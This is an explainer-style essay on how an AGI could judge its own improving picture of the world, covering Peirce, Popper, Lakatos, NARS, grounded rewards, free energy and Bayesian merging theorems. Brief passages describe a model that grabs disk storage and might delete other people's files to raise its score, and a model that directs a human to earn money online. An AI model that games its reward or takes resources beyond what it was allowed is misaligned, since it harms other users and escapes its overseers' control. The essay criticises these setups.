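The system sealed off with its telescope will never learn about the astronomers' vote, but it can keep refining the orbits it calculates. It can't tell whether the new orbits are better by comparing its model directly with the solar system, because each look through the telescope only gives it one more observation to fit into the model. Human scientists are in the same position, because nobody gives them the right answers and they can learn about the world only by observing it. Philosophers of science have therefore long asked what it means for a whole body of theory to improve, and their answers apply fairly directly to an AGI that has to judge its own progress.

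### Where inquiry would end

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, wrote in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. In his example, several people measure the speed of light. One watches the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another uses the apparent shifts of the stars, and a third uses a rotating mirror in a laboratory. At first they get different figures. As each improves her own method, the figures move towards the same value, even though nobody is trying to match anyone else.

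A year earlier, in *The Fixation of Belief*, Peirce had compared this with other ways of settling an opinion. You can cling to what you already believe, a government can impose a doctrine, or you can accept whatever seems agreeable to reason. Any of these might produce a stable, even unanimous opinion, but Peirce rejected them because he wanted something "upon which our thinking has no effect" to settle the matter. His investigators needn't be human. He allowed that people might hold an arbitrary opinion for as long as the species lasts, but thought a later species that investigated would still reach the true one.

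So the kitchen robot could be one of Peirce's investigators, as long as it keeps squeezing things. But nobody has reached the end of inquiry, so his definition doesn't help a learner choose between this month's world model and last month's, both of which are probably wrong somewhere.

### Comparing two false theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this matters. If you think that inquiry aims at the truth, that it makes progress, and that nearly all our theories are false, you have to hold that some false theories are closer to the truth than others. Karl Popper tried to define this closeness, which he called verisimilitude, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). On his definition, theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if:

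- every true statement that follows from *B* also follows from *A*;
- every false statement that follows from *A* also follows from *B*;
- *A* has at least one true consequence that *B* lacks, or *B* has at least one false consequence that *A* lacks.

In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that no false theory can be better than another false theory by this definition. Suppose the roll on the robot's table is stale and the bottle is full. The robot's old theory is "the roll is fresh", and its new theory is "the roll is fresh and the bottle is full". The new theory adds a truth, which looks like an improvement, but it also adds a falsehood, because the new theory as a whole is false and doesn't follow from the old one.

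The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* gives this half of the proof in general form. Let *a* be a truth that follows from *A* but not from *B*. Since *A* is false, some falsehood *f* follows from it. Then "*a* and *f*" also follows from *A*, and it is false. It can't follow from *B*, because then *a* would too. So *A* has a false consequence that *B* lacks, and the second condition fails.

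Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* shows that removing a falsehood doesn't help. Let *g* be a falsehood that follows from *B* but not from *A*, and let *f* again be a falsehood that follows from *A*. Logicians count "if *f* then *g*" as true whenever *f* is false. This conditional follows from *B* because *g* does. It can't follow from *A*, because *f* follows from *A*, and then *g* would too. So *B* has a true consequence that *A* lacks, and the first condition fails.

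Tichý suggested counting a theory's mistakes instead. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster said it would be cold, rainy and windy, and another said it would be cold, dry and still. The first made one mistake and the second made three, so the first was closer to the truth.

Miller replied by inventing two words. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone can translate the forecasts into the new words without losing anything:

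| | Hot? Rainy? Windy? | Hot? Minnesotan? Arizonan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's weather | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| First forecast | No, yes, yes (one mistake) | No, no, no (three mistakes) |
| Second forecast | No, no, no (three mistakes) | No, yes, yes (one mistake) |

The ranking has reversed, though neither the forecasts nor the weather changed. A creature whose sensors responded directly to "Minnesotan" weather would find "rainy" as contrived as we might find "Minnesotan". The same problem arises for a robot that regroups the things on its table every month. It could make fewer mistakes when judged by its new groups and more when judged by its old ones. Judging whether it has improved requires first choosing a fixed set of questions for it to answer.

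### Predicting something new

Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that we judge a series of theories by how it develops. He called such a series a research programme. Its supporters keep a few central claims and adjust the assumptions around them when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only make the theories fit what people already know.

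In the 1840s, for example, Uranus wasn't where Newton's laws implied it should be. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated that planet's position. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the calculations, Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Physicists explained Mercury's orbit only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915. Vulcan had been about as reasonable a guess as Neptune, and astronomers found out which planet existed by looking for both.

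Lakatos's test is fairly easy to apply to the robot that tidies its groups with its grippers switched off. Suppose the new groups imply that a rubber glove the robot has never touched will spring back when squeezed. That is a new prediction, so the robot has made what Lakatos called theoretical progress. It makes empirical progress only if some such prediction succeeds, and it can't find out whether this one does until it squeezes the glove.

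His student Elie Zahar added that an already known fact can support a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, but Zahar thought it still supported Einstein's theory of general relativity. Engineers follow much the same rule when they test a network on data they kept out of its training.

Lakatos didn't say how long to wait before abandoning a degenerating programme, and a programme can degenerate for years and then recover. Confirmation can also be slow. Copernicus's system implied that nearby stars should seem to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers didn't measure such a shift until the 1830s, almost three centuries after he published it. Paul Feyerabend complained that without a time limit, nobody can use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up. An AGI that judged itself by this standard could always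 claim that its best predictions hadn't been confirmed yet.

### Truth measured against experience

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, has built NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a reasoning program in which the truth of a statement is just the state of the evidence for it. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) contrasts this approach with the standard one in logic, where an interpretation connects words to objects and a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. The standard approach requires a description of the facts, which the programmer may have but the system doesn't.

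NARS therefore gives every statement two numbers. If *w* is the total amount of evidence about the statement and *w*⁺ is the part that supports it, then:

frequency: *f* = *w*⁺ / *w*

confidence: *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

The constant *k* stands for an amount of evidence that might arrive in the near future, and Wang normally sets it to 1. Suppose the robot squeezes ten rolls and nine spring back. The statement "rolls are springy" then has frequency *f* = 9/10 and confidence *c* = 10/11, or about 0.91. One more roll could move the frequency down to 9/11 or up to 10/11. The gap between those values is 1/11, which equals 1 − *c*, so the higher the confidence, the less the next piece of evidence can change the frequency.

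NARS also has a rule for combining evidence. If the robot squeezes ten more rolls and only three spring back, its totals are 12 out of 20. The frequency falls to 0.6 and the confidence rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. So confidence can't measure the robot's improvement, because it rises with every squeeze, including those that show the robot was wrong.

Wang describes truth in this sense as "subjective, but not arbitrary". It depends on what the system has experienced, but the system can't choose what its experience supports. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he concludes that systems with different sensors will form different views of the same physical world, and that none of these views is the correct or objective one.

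Theories that judge beliefs by one another face a standard objection, often called the isolation objection. Moritz Schlick pointed out in 1934 that if consistency were enough for truth, a carefully written fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. Laurence BonJour, who defended a theory of this type in 1985, answered that an acceptable set of beliefs must also give weight to observations, which come to us without our choosing them. That seems right, but it answers the objection by adding contact with the world to the theory.

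NARS already has such contact. It combines two bodies of evidence only when they come from different parts of its experience, so the robot can't become more confident by counting the same ten rolls twice. That would be like Wittgenstein's example of someone buying a second copy of the morning paper to check that the first is true.

The robot's experience can still mislead it. If someone swaps every stale roll for a fresh one before the robot's gripper reaches it, the robot will collect strong evidence that rolls never go stale. Wang accepts that anyone who controls the system's experience can make it believe something false, but says that "false" is then the observer's judgment, based on evidence the system doesn't have yet. This explains why the robot isn't to blame, but the rolls in the bread bin are still going stale, so the robot can be wrong about them. Wang also accepts that a natural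 world exists independently of us. His pair of numbers seems better understood as a measure of how well experience supports a statement than of whether the statement is true.

A more practical difficulty is that the version of NARS Wang describes in 2004 has no sensors. It receives sentences in a formal language from a person or another computer, so a user's mistaken beliefs can enter its experience, just as a squeeze would enter the robot's. Grounding a system in its experience doesn't determine whether the world or other people will correct it.

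### Rewards without raters

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), want AI systems to learn from the effects of their actions in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to rewards that depend on what they call human prejudgement, where a person judges a system's proposed action before anyone knows its effects. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate. For example, an expert may reject a cake recipe after reading it, even though people would have loved the cake.

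"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A person can supply one by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty, because she is reporting a result instead of guessing at it. A health assistant could use resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a system that designs materials could use measurements of strength.

Without such contact, Silver and Sutton write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by invoking spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by running experiments. Silver and Sutton's example of a system that has moved beyond its human data is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with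 about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

However, their list of grounded signals mixes external reality with consensus reality. It includes distance and energy consumption, but also profit, "likes" and exam results. They suggest that an assistant helping someone learn Spanish could use the learner's exam results as its reward. That is sensible, but it calibrates the assistant against people, because Spanish consists of conventions.

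People also decide which signals count. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward. The user's later feedback would adjust the combination. So people set the standard that the agent must meet in the world. There is a separate dispute about whether they could set it reliably enough. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a forum reply, agrees that powerful future systems may learn this way, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare.

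### Doing without the human scale

Some researchers want to take people out of the assessment as well. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, argues that we have no good reason to judge an AGI by how closely it resembles us, because a system built by people won't necessarily develop as people did. He expects such systems to form their own aims and to move steadily further from us in their values and worldviews, so we would learn less and less by testing for resemblance.

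He would ask instead how complex a system's responses are, how closely they fit different situations, and how evenly they succeed across everything its senses can detect. One of his examples is a cichlid fish that lays its eggs in empty snail shells. If a predator appears while it is positioning the shells, the fish has to drop one whole pattern of behaviour and start another. We can judge how well it does this without asking whether it behaves like a person.

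A machine has no built-in standard of success, as a fish has in surviving and breeding, so someone still has to define success for it. Dolgikh's own informal trial shows how easy it is to go back to judging machines by human standards. He gave a GPT model of the time a scrambled, unpunctuated English riddle about whether "bax" is less than "jax", and it failed. The model could have passed only by reading the riddle as he meant it. He admits that the trial has no statistical weight, and it doesn't show how newer models would do.

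*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) argues that human benchmarks could do harm. If a system discovered something new, a benchmark based on what people already believe would probably mark it as an error. For example, a physics examiner in 1900 would have marked Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit wrong.

Their alternative is a number that can grow without limit and that the system can influence but can't easily fake, such as the balance of a trading account. In their main example, the number is disk space. A language model writes scripts to take over more storage, an automatic checker measures how much each script gained, and the successful scripts become training data for the next version. A solution counts as correct if and only if it gains space. Alhajir and colleagues hope that this check will also prevent the decay that can occur when models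 train on their own output.

The checker doesn't rely on human opinions, but Alhajir and colleagues chose disk space as the measure of improvement, and it isn't obvious why gaining more disk space should mean having a better picture of the world. A program that found one way to delete other people's files would keep improving its score by repeating it, while learning nothing. They reply in effect that the program will keep meeting obstacles that force it to learn new skills. But they also say that people would steer the program by setting up those obstacles, so how much it has to learn would depend on how well people chose them.

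### The dark room

A system can improve its predictions either by understanding its experience or by arranging to have experiences that are easy to predict. Accuracy of prediction may therefore be no more neutral a measure than disk space, although Sutton writes in a set of lecture slides that "to know is to predict experience".

The objection arose over the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that perception, action and learning all reduce the mismatch between an organism's model and its observations. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, set out the quantity that the organism is supposed to keep low:

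*F* = E*q*[−log *p*(*O* | *z*)] + *D*KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *O* stands for the observations, *z* for their hidden causes, *p* for the organism's model and *q* for its current beliefs about the causes. The first term is large when those beliefs explain the observations badly. The second is large when the observations have moved the beliefs far from what the model predicted beforehand.

Suppose the robot folds its grippers, switches off the light and stays still. Every observation is the same as the last, so the first term soon becomes about as small as it can be. Nothing pushes the beliefs away from the model, so the second term is close to zero. By this measure the robot is doing very well, so why don't animals find a dark room and stay there?

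Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal's body and history give it a model in which it is usually warm and fed. Staying in the dark room would make it cold and hungry, which would be very surprising for a creature of its kind, so it leaves to look for food.

This explains the animals well enough, because evolution gave them those expectations. The robot doesn't eat, so an engineer who wants it to leave the room has to program it to expect that it will often be squeezing things, which means she has chosen its standard.

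Another remedy is to reward the learner for getting better at prediction, and not for predicting well. Cao and Yang discuss a version of this known as compression progress. Let *h* be everything that a system has observed, and let *L*(*h*; *θ*) be the length of the shortest description of *h* that it can give with model *θ*. When it revises its old model into a new one, its reward is the saving:

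reward = *L*(*h*; *θ*old) − *L*(*h*; *θ*new)

A system rewarded for improving its model gets the most reward from things it doesn't yet understand but can learn to understand. A dark room soon gives no reward because there is nothing left to learn about it, and television static gives none because no model can shorten the description of random noise. This reward is probably the closest anyone has come to a formula for the view that a worldview should be judged by whether it improves on the earlier one. It still depends on testing both the old and new models against observations from outside the system, so the system isn't the only judge.

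### Who sets the problem?

All these measures assume that someone can say in advance what kind of change counts as improvement. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think this leaves out the most general part of intelligence. They criticise definitions like Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, which treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Such definitions start with an agent, an environment and a goal, and ignore the process that produced them. Giving the agent a universal goal wouldn't solve the problem, because any action that served one part of that goal would damage another.

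In their account, intelligence in the deeper sense is the process in which agents, goals and problems take shape together. They compare it to an argument between two people who don't know where it will end, and whose disagreement may change as they come to understand each other. Their main example is evolution. A living creature is an excellent solution to a set of problems that nobody stated beforehand, and we work out what those problems were by watching the creature live.

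This is a plausible account of where standards come from, but it is much weaker as a standard itself, because if we can only infer the problem from the solution, anything that survives will have solved something. Weinbaum and Veitas accept that, by this account, galaxies and rivers also have a limited kind of intelligence. Their idea would be hard to use to show that the robot's new groups were worse than its old ones.

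Cao and Yang take up a similar question but keep a standard that someone could calculate. They ask when a new concept is worth adding to a system's vocabulary, and give two conditions:

- The concept must repay its cost. The description of the concept, plus the solutions that use it, must be shorter in total than the solutions were without it.
- The concept must make some tasks solvable that the system couldn't solve before within its budget for searching.

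Suppose it takes ten symbols of the robot's internal code to describe something that gives when squeezed and then returns to its shape. Eight of its plans contain this description, which makes 80 symbols. If it spends 12 symbols on defining a new concept, "springy", and then one symbol each time it uses it, the total falls to 20. Suppose also that the robot can only search for plans of up to 15 symbols. A plan that mentions the property twice was out of reach at 20 symbols, and now the two mentions take up only two. (As Cao and Yang write the conditions, the second nearly guarantees the first. They count an unsolvable task as infinitely long, so any finite total is an improvement on it.)

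The robot could partly work this out with its grippers off. It can count symbols and discover that fewer groups would make its plans shorter, but it can't find out whether the shorter plans still work.

Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping such concepts the vocabulary gap. To illustrate it, they ask whether a model that has never seen any mathematics would form the concept of number by itself after looking at five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system would, though they don't report an experiment.

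They think a second difficulty, the verifier gap, is more fundamental. A drug trial is slow, but researchers know what result would count as success. Copernicus's supporters also knew what measurement they were waiting for. With a new concept, people may not know even what would count as success. When physicists introduced entropy, much of its value lay in theories and technologies that people couldn't yet describe, so no test of the time could have measured that value. Compression progress doesn't solve this, because it can only reward a concept for making accessible experience easier to describe.

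Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of this they can do without people:

| Level | What the system does by itself | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Answers within fixed concepts, with no cycle of testing and improvement | Standard language-model assistants |
| 1 | Improves its answers repeatedly, using a test that people supply | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| 2 | Builds some reusable concepts, but people supply the tasks and the scoring | DreamCoder |
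| 3 | Invents concepts and revises its own standards | None, as of July 2026 |

DreamCoder, for example, finds pieces of code that recur in its solutions, stores them in a library and uses them to write later programs. Its vocabulary grows, but it can't change which problems it tries to solve. The top level is empty, so the full version of the view that an AGI can be its own judge has no clear example yet.

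Cao and Yang suggest that open-ended AI may need populations of systems that explore in different directions and keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. They think human science works in roughly this way. Such a population would again give an AGI a community, though its members, like Peirce's investigators, needn't be human.

### An outside world, but not a body

How much contact with the world would all this require? Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent system needs an external environment with consistent rules, but that the environment can be digital. They define intelligence as having four abilities and consider each in turn:

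- Motivation needs grounding. A system that only manipulates symbols has no reason to treat one state as better than another, so the values have to come from something outside the symbols.
- Prediction doesn't need it. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
- Understanding causes needs it, because the system must act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience needs it, because the system must be able to tell good results from bad ones.

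Ma and Narayanan argue that none of these requires a body. They imagine a language model that runs on a server, uses the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code, compare what each kind of work brings in, and do more of whatever pays. A person would help with tasks such as identity checks, but only on the model's instructions. Ma and Narayanan concede that intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, since a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how they define intelligence.

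The argument about prediction helps answer the isolation objection. A language model can keep getting better at predicting text without ever dealing with the things the text is about, but it is still corrected by the next word that somebody actually wrote. So the model is connected to something outside itself, but only to what people say.

Ma and Narayanan's requirement of consistency doesn't guarantee a true picture of the world we live in. Suppose engineers train a robot in a simulated kitchen where the rules are perfectly consistent but rolls never go stale. Its predictions about that kitchen improve every week, so it is grounded by their definition. In a real kitchen, though, it will expect a week-old roll to still be soft.

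## Mathematical results on when separate learners come to agree

If engineers move the robot from the simulated kitchen to a real one, its forecasts will start to fail as soon as the rolls go stale. A robot that has always worked in real kitchens won't have this problem. If both robots watch the same rolls without communicating, the newcomer's forecasts may eventually match the other robot's. For idealised learners, this depends mainly on whether the newcomer already gave some probability to rolls going stale.

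### Two learners and one coin

The idealised learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis it considers. When data come in, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a learner gives each possibility 1/2. After one head the products are 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 2/3. After one tail it falls to 0, and no later flip can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

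Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea that such learners' forecasts grow closer to work by Bruno de Finetti in 1937. He credits what appears to be the first general theorem to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, in 1962. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that two learners give to everything that might happen in an endless series of observations. Suppose each gives some probability to everything the other thinks possible:

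*P*(*A*) = 0 if and only if *Q*(*A*) = 0, for every event *A*

After *n* shared observations, we can measure their disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event:

*d*ₙ = max over *A* of |*P*(*A* | first *n* observations) − *Q*(*A* | first *n* observations)|

Blackwell and Dubins proved that both learners assign probability 1 to *d*ₙ shrinking to zero. Parmigiani (2012) summarized this result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* by saying that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they have enough data in common.

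The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two learners gave to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a positive number. If the learners kept making different forecasts, new observations would keep moving the ratio, so their forecasts must converge too.

The lecture's example has a sceptic and an optimist watching the same coin. The sceptic starts out as if she had already seen nine flips with one head, and the optimist as if he had seen nine flips with eight heads. After *n* real flips with *k* heads, she gives the next flip a (1 + *k*)/(9 + *n*) chance of landing heads, and he gives it (8 + *k*)/(9 + *n*). The gap between them is always 7/(*n* + 9), whatever the coin does. If 65% of the flips land heads, their forecasts go like this:

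| Flips | Heads | Sceptic | Optimist | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 11% | 89% | 78 |
| 20 | 13 | 48% | 72% | 24 |
| 100 | 65 | 61% | 67% | 6 |
| 600 | 390 | 64% | 65% | 1 |

Their views of the distant future converge more slowly. In QuantEcon's simulation, *d*ₙ fell only from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips, because it covers every future event, including whether the long-run share of heads will be above or below some exact figure. By the lecture's approximation, *d*ₙ is about 5.85/√*n* for a coin like this one, so it would take roughly 13,700 flips to reach 0.05.

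Strictly speaking, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to a coin with a fixed 65% chance of heads, because both learners spread their belief over every possible bias and so give probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers that case. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about what learners should expect. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, under the theorem's Bayesian interpretation, a forecaster believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. That expectation could be wrong if the forecaster's beliefs left out what the world is actually like.

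Now add a dogmatist, who is certain that the coin either is fair or lands heads 40% of the time, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Suppose 65 of the first 100 flips land heads. This is (0.5/0.4)⁶⁵ × (0.5/0.6)³⁵, or about 3,400, times as probable if the coin is fair, so the dogmatist becomes almost certain that it is. More flips like these make him more certain still, so his forecast for heads stays close to 50% for ever, while the sceptic's and the optimist's approach 65%. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this kind of failure is general, because the condition on what each learner thinks possible is essentially necessary for forecasts to merge.

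The theorem supports the view that an AGI must be corrected by the world. The sceptic and the optimist come to agree without talking to anyone, as Peirce's investigators did about the speed of light. The dogmatist's case counts against the view that a system can be judged by its own improvement. His forecast improved from 45% to 50%, which is closer to the truth, but it can't improve any further, and he can't discover this from his own beliefs.

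Real systems violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Neural networks don't update by Bayes's rule, and two robots in different kitchens don't see the same data. The most serious problem is probably the dogmatist's, because a network may be unable to represent the truth even if it never outputs a probability of exactly zero. For example, it may have no memory of how old a roll is. It will then settle on the least bad picture it can represent.

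### The same forecasts with different concepts

Suppose all this goes well and two learners end up making identical forecasts. They may still describe the world differently. Imagine three robots listening to a kitchen timer that beeps for one second, falls silent for one second, and repeats. Robot A has two internal states, one for sound and one for silence. Robots B and C also keep track of whether each beep is odd or even, but C started listening one beep later:

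| Second | Timer | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Beep | Sound | Even beep | Odd beep |
| 4 | Silence | Silence | After an even beep | After an odd beep |
| 5 | Beep | Sound | Odd beep | Even beep |
| 6 | Silence | Silence | After an odd beep | After an even beep |

All three forecast every second perfectly. We can translate B's states into A's by dropping "odd" and "even", but we can't translate A's into B's, because A makes no such distinction. B and C both make it, but they disagree about every beep. More beeps won't settle which of them is right, because nothing in the timer makes a beep odd or even. To use the word "odd" to coordinate, B and C have to agree on where to start counting.

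A learner that preferred short descriptions would drop the distinction, since it uses memory without improving any forecast. That remedy doesn't always work. An exercise in the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes Ann and Bob, who see the same reading of an unknown quantity but disagree about whether the reading is too high by a fixed amount. Suppose Ann thinks their only thermometer is accurate, Bob thinks it reads two degrees high, and it keeps showing about 20 degrees. Ann concludes that the room is at 20 degrees and Bob that it is at 18. Both expect the next reading to be 20, so further readings will never settle their disagreement. But one of them is wrong about external reality, and a second thermometer that they both trusted could show which.

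So learners whose forecasts merge won't necessarily share a vocabulary or agree about things they can't observe directly. (Researchers have to measure how similar trained networks are inside.) A system corrected only by the world may therefore not end up with concepts that people can use. But the result also weakens the view that a system with different concepts must have a worse picture of the world, because Robot A's forecasts are as good as Robot B's.

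### What talking adds

Robert Aumann's theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) covers learners who know each other's opinions. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior but different private information, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. As QuantEcon points out, this setup differs from Blackwell and Dubins's, in which learners have different priors and the same data.

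The short proof starts with the set of all situations that remain possible given what Ann and Bob commonly know. Ann's private information sorts these situations into groups, and her probability for the event must be the same in every group, say 1/3, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. So the probability of the event across the whole set is 1/3. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability must equal the probability of the event across the whole set. He and Ann started from the same prior, so his must also be 1/3.

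John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) how people could get to that point. If there are finitely many possibilities and they take turns announcing their probabilities, they will agree after finitely many announcements. Suppose someone puts a roll in one of nine drawers, each equally likely, and Ann and Bob want to know the probability that it is in drawer 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether it is in drawers 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in drawers 1–4, in drawers 5–8 or in drawer 9. The roll is in drawer 1.

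1. Ann knows that the roll is in drawers 1–3, so she announces 1/3. If it were in 7–9 she would have announced 0, so everyone can rule those drawers out.
2. Bob knows that it is in drawers 1–4 and announces 1/2. He would have announced 0 if it were in 5 or 6, so those are ruled out too.
3. Ann announces 1/3 again. If the roll were in drawer 4, she would have known by now and announced 1.
4. Bob can therefore rule out drawer 4, and he changes his answer to 1/3.

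Ann never tells Bob that her drawers are 1–3. He works it out because she repeated the same number after hearing his.

Agreement reached in this way can still leave information unused. Suppose Ann and Bob each flip a fair coin that the other can't see, and they want the probability that the coins match. Each announces 1/2, and repeating the announcements would never change that. They agree, but if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match.

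These theorems give some support to the view that an AGI must keep agreeing with people. If the AGI and a person had the same prior and had fully taken in each other's estimates, a lasting disagreement would mean that at least one of them had made a mistake. But the theorems could apply equally well to two robots, so they give people no special role. They also assume a common vocabulary, in which Ann and Bob already mean the same thing by "drawer 4".

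The common prior is the least realistic assumption. It requires Ann and Bob to have given the same probability to everything before either saw anything. A person's starting expectations come from evolution, while a robot's depend on its design, so there is little reason to expect them to match. Long experience of the same data could bring them closer, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, but a robot that has operated in a warehouse and a person who has lived in a town haven't had the same experience. Their disagreements may come from different priors, and exchanging estimates won't necessarily resolve them.

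### Why a capable agent must contain a model

The learners so far only make forecasts. An agent that acts could perhaps do well without any picture of the world, by learning which action works in which situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a wide enough range of goals this is impossible. Their setting is deliberately simple:

- The world has finitely many states, a route leads from each state to every other, and the rules never change.
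- The agent sees the current state completely and chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal is a chain of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such chains.
- For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof gives the agent choices that reveal the probabilities it acts on. Suppose we want to know what chance the kitchen robot assigns to a roll springing back when squeezed, and the true chance is 90%. The robot can succeed by pressing the left button and then having the roll spring back at most *k* times in ten squeezes, or by pressing the right button and then having it spring back more than *k* times. When *k* is 8, the right option succeeds 74% of the time, so a capable robot should press right. When *k* is 9, the left option succeeds 65% of the time, so it should press left. The point where the robot switches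 shows that it treats the chance as about 90%, even if nothing inside it looks like a probability.

If *P* is the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the chance recovered from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues proved that:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a roll that springs back 90% of the time and an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points when *n* = 11, 4.5 points when *n* = 101 and 1.4 points when *n* = 1,001. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. But an agent that pursues only goals it can reach in its next step needs no model. Richens and colleagues proved that the chances of each outcome cannot be worked out from the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one.

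They also tried the method on agents trained in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, about the same rate as in the theorem.

This is probably the strongest mathematical support for the view that an AGI must be corrected by the world. To be competent, the AGI needs a model that matches external reality, and the theorem doesn't involve people. The result is also useful to the view based on self-improvement, because an agent that learned to reach longer goals would have improved its model in a way outsiders could check.

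People become relevant again when an agent's goals involve them. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer and tell her the machine is broken. If it tells her, its success depends on whether she understands the message. The meaning of "broken" is a convention, but to the robot it is also a fact about how the world responds to its actions. An agent that had to succeed at many such goals would have to learn our conventions for the same reason it has to learn about rolls.

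The theorem leaves a lot open:

- It shows that someone could work out a model from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses that model to plan, or what the agent can be said to know.
- Whoever questions the agent writes the goals in terms of a given list of states, and the recovered model uses the same list. So the agent's own concepts could be quite different, as with the robots listening to the timer.
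- The agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An error of one percentage point is trivial for something that happens 90% of the time, but not for something that happens once in a thousand tries.
- The recovered chances don't reveal the direction of cause between two things that change together. The same chances usually fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X".

Real environments also violate the theorem's assumptions. For example, the robot can't see how old a roll is, so it observes the state of its kitchen only partly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random. For randomising agents, the result requires a failure rate below 1/2, and the recovered model is less precise. The paper also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer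 goals than the original theorem required.

The assumption of even competence is harder to defend. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose without randomness and look only at the current state. They proved that unless such an agent is perfect, no upper limit on its failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every length. An agent that buys things online may handle nearly every page well but fail whenever it has to log in, and long enough goals will expose that weakness. Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time. Where the agent passes, they can guarantee a smaller error than Richens and colleagues can for short goals. However, their procedure needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can only certify an agent's model where someone already knows that probability.

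### Grounded, and still wrong

An agent could have an accurate model of the world it trained in and still fail when that world changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this case using a formal definition of grounding. An AI system is grounded in an environment if, for every decision *d* that it could take there:

*P̂*(*V* | do(*d*)) = *P*(*V* | do(*d*))

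Here *V* stands for everything the model describes, *P̂* for the system's beliefs and *P* for the real probabilities. "Do(*d*)" means that the system takes the decision itself rather than seeing someone else take it. This is perfect calibration against the world for one environment. It has no bearing on whether any state or word refers to a particular thing, so it is much narrower than what philosophers usually mean by grounding.

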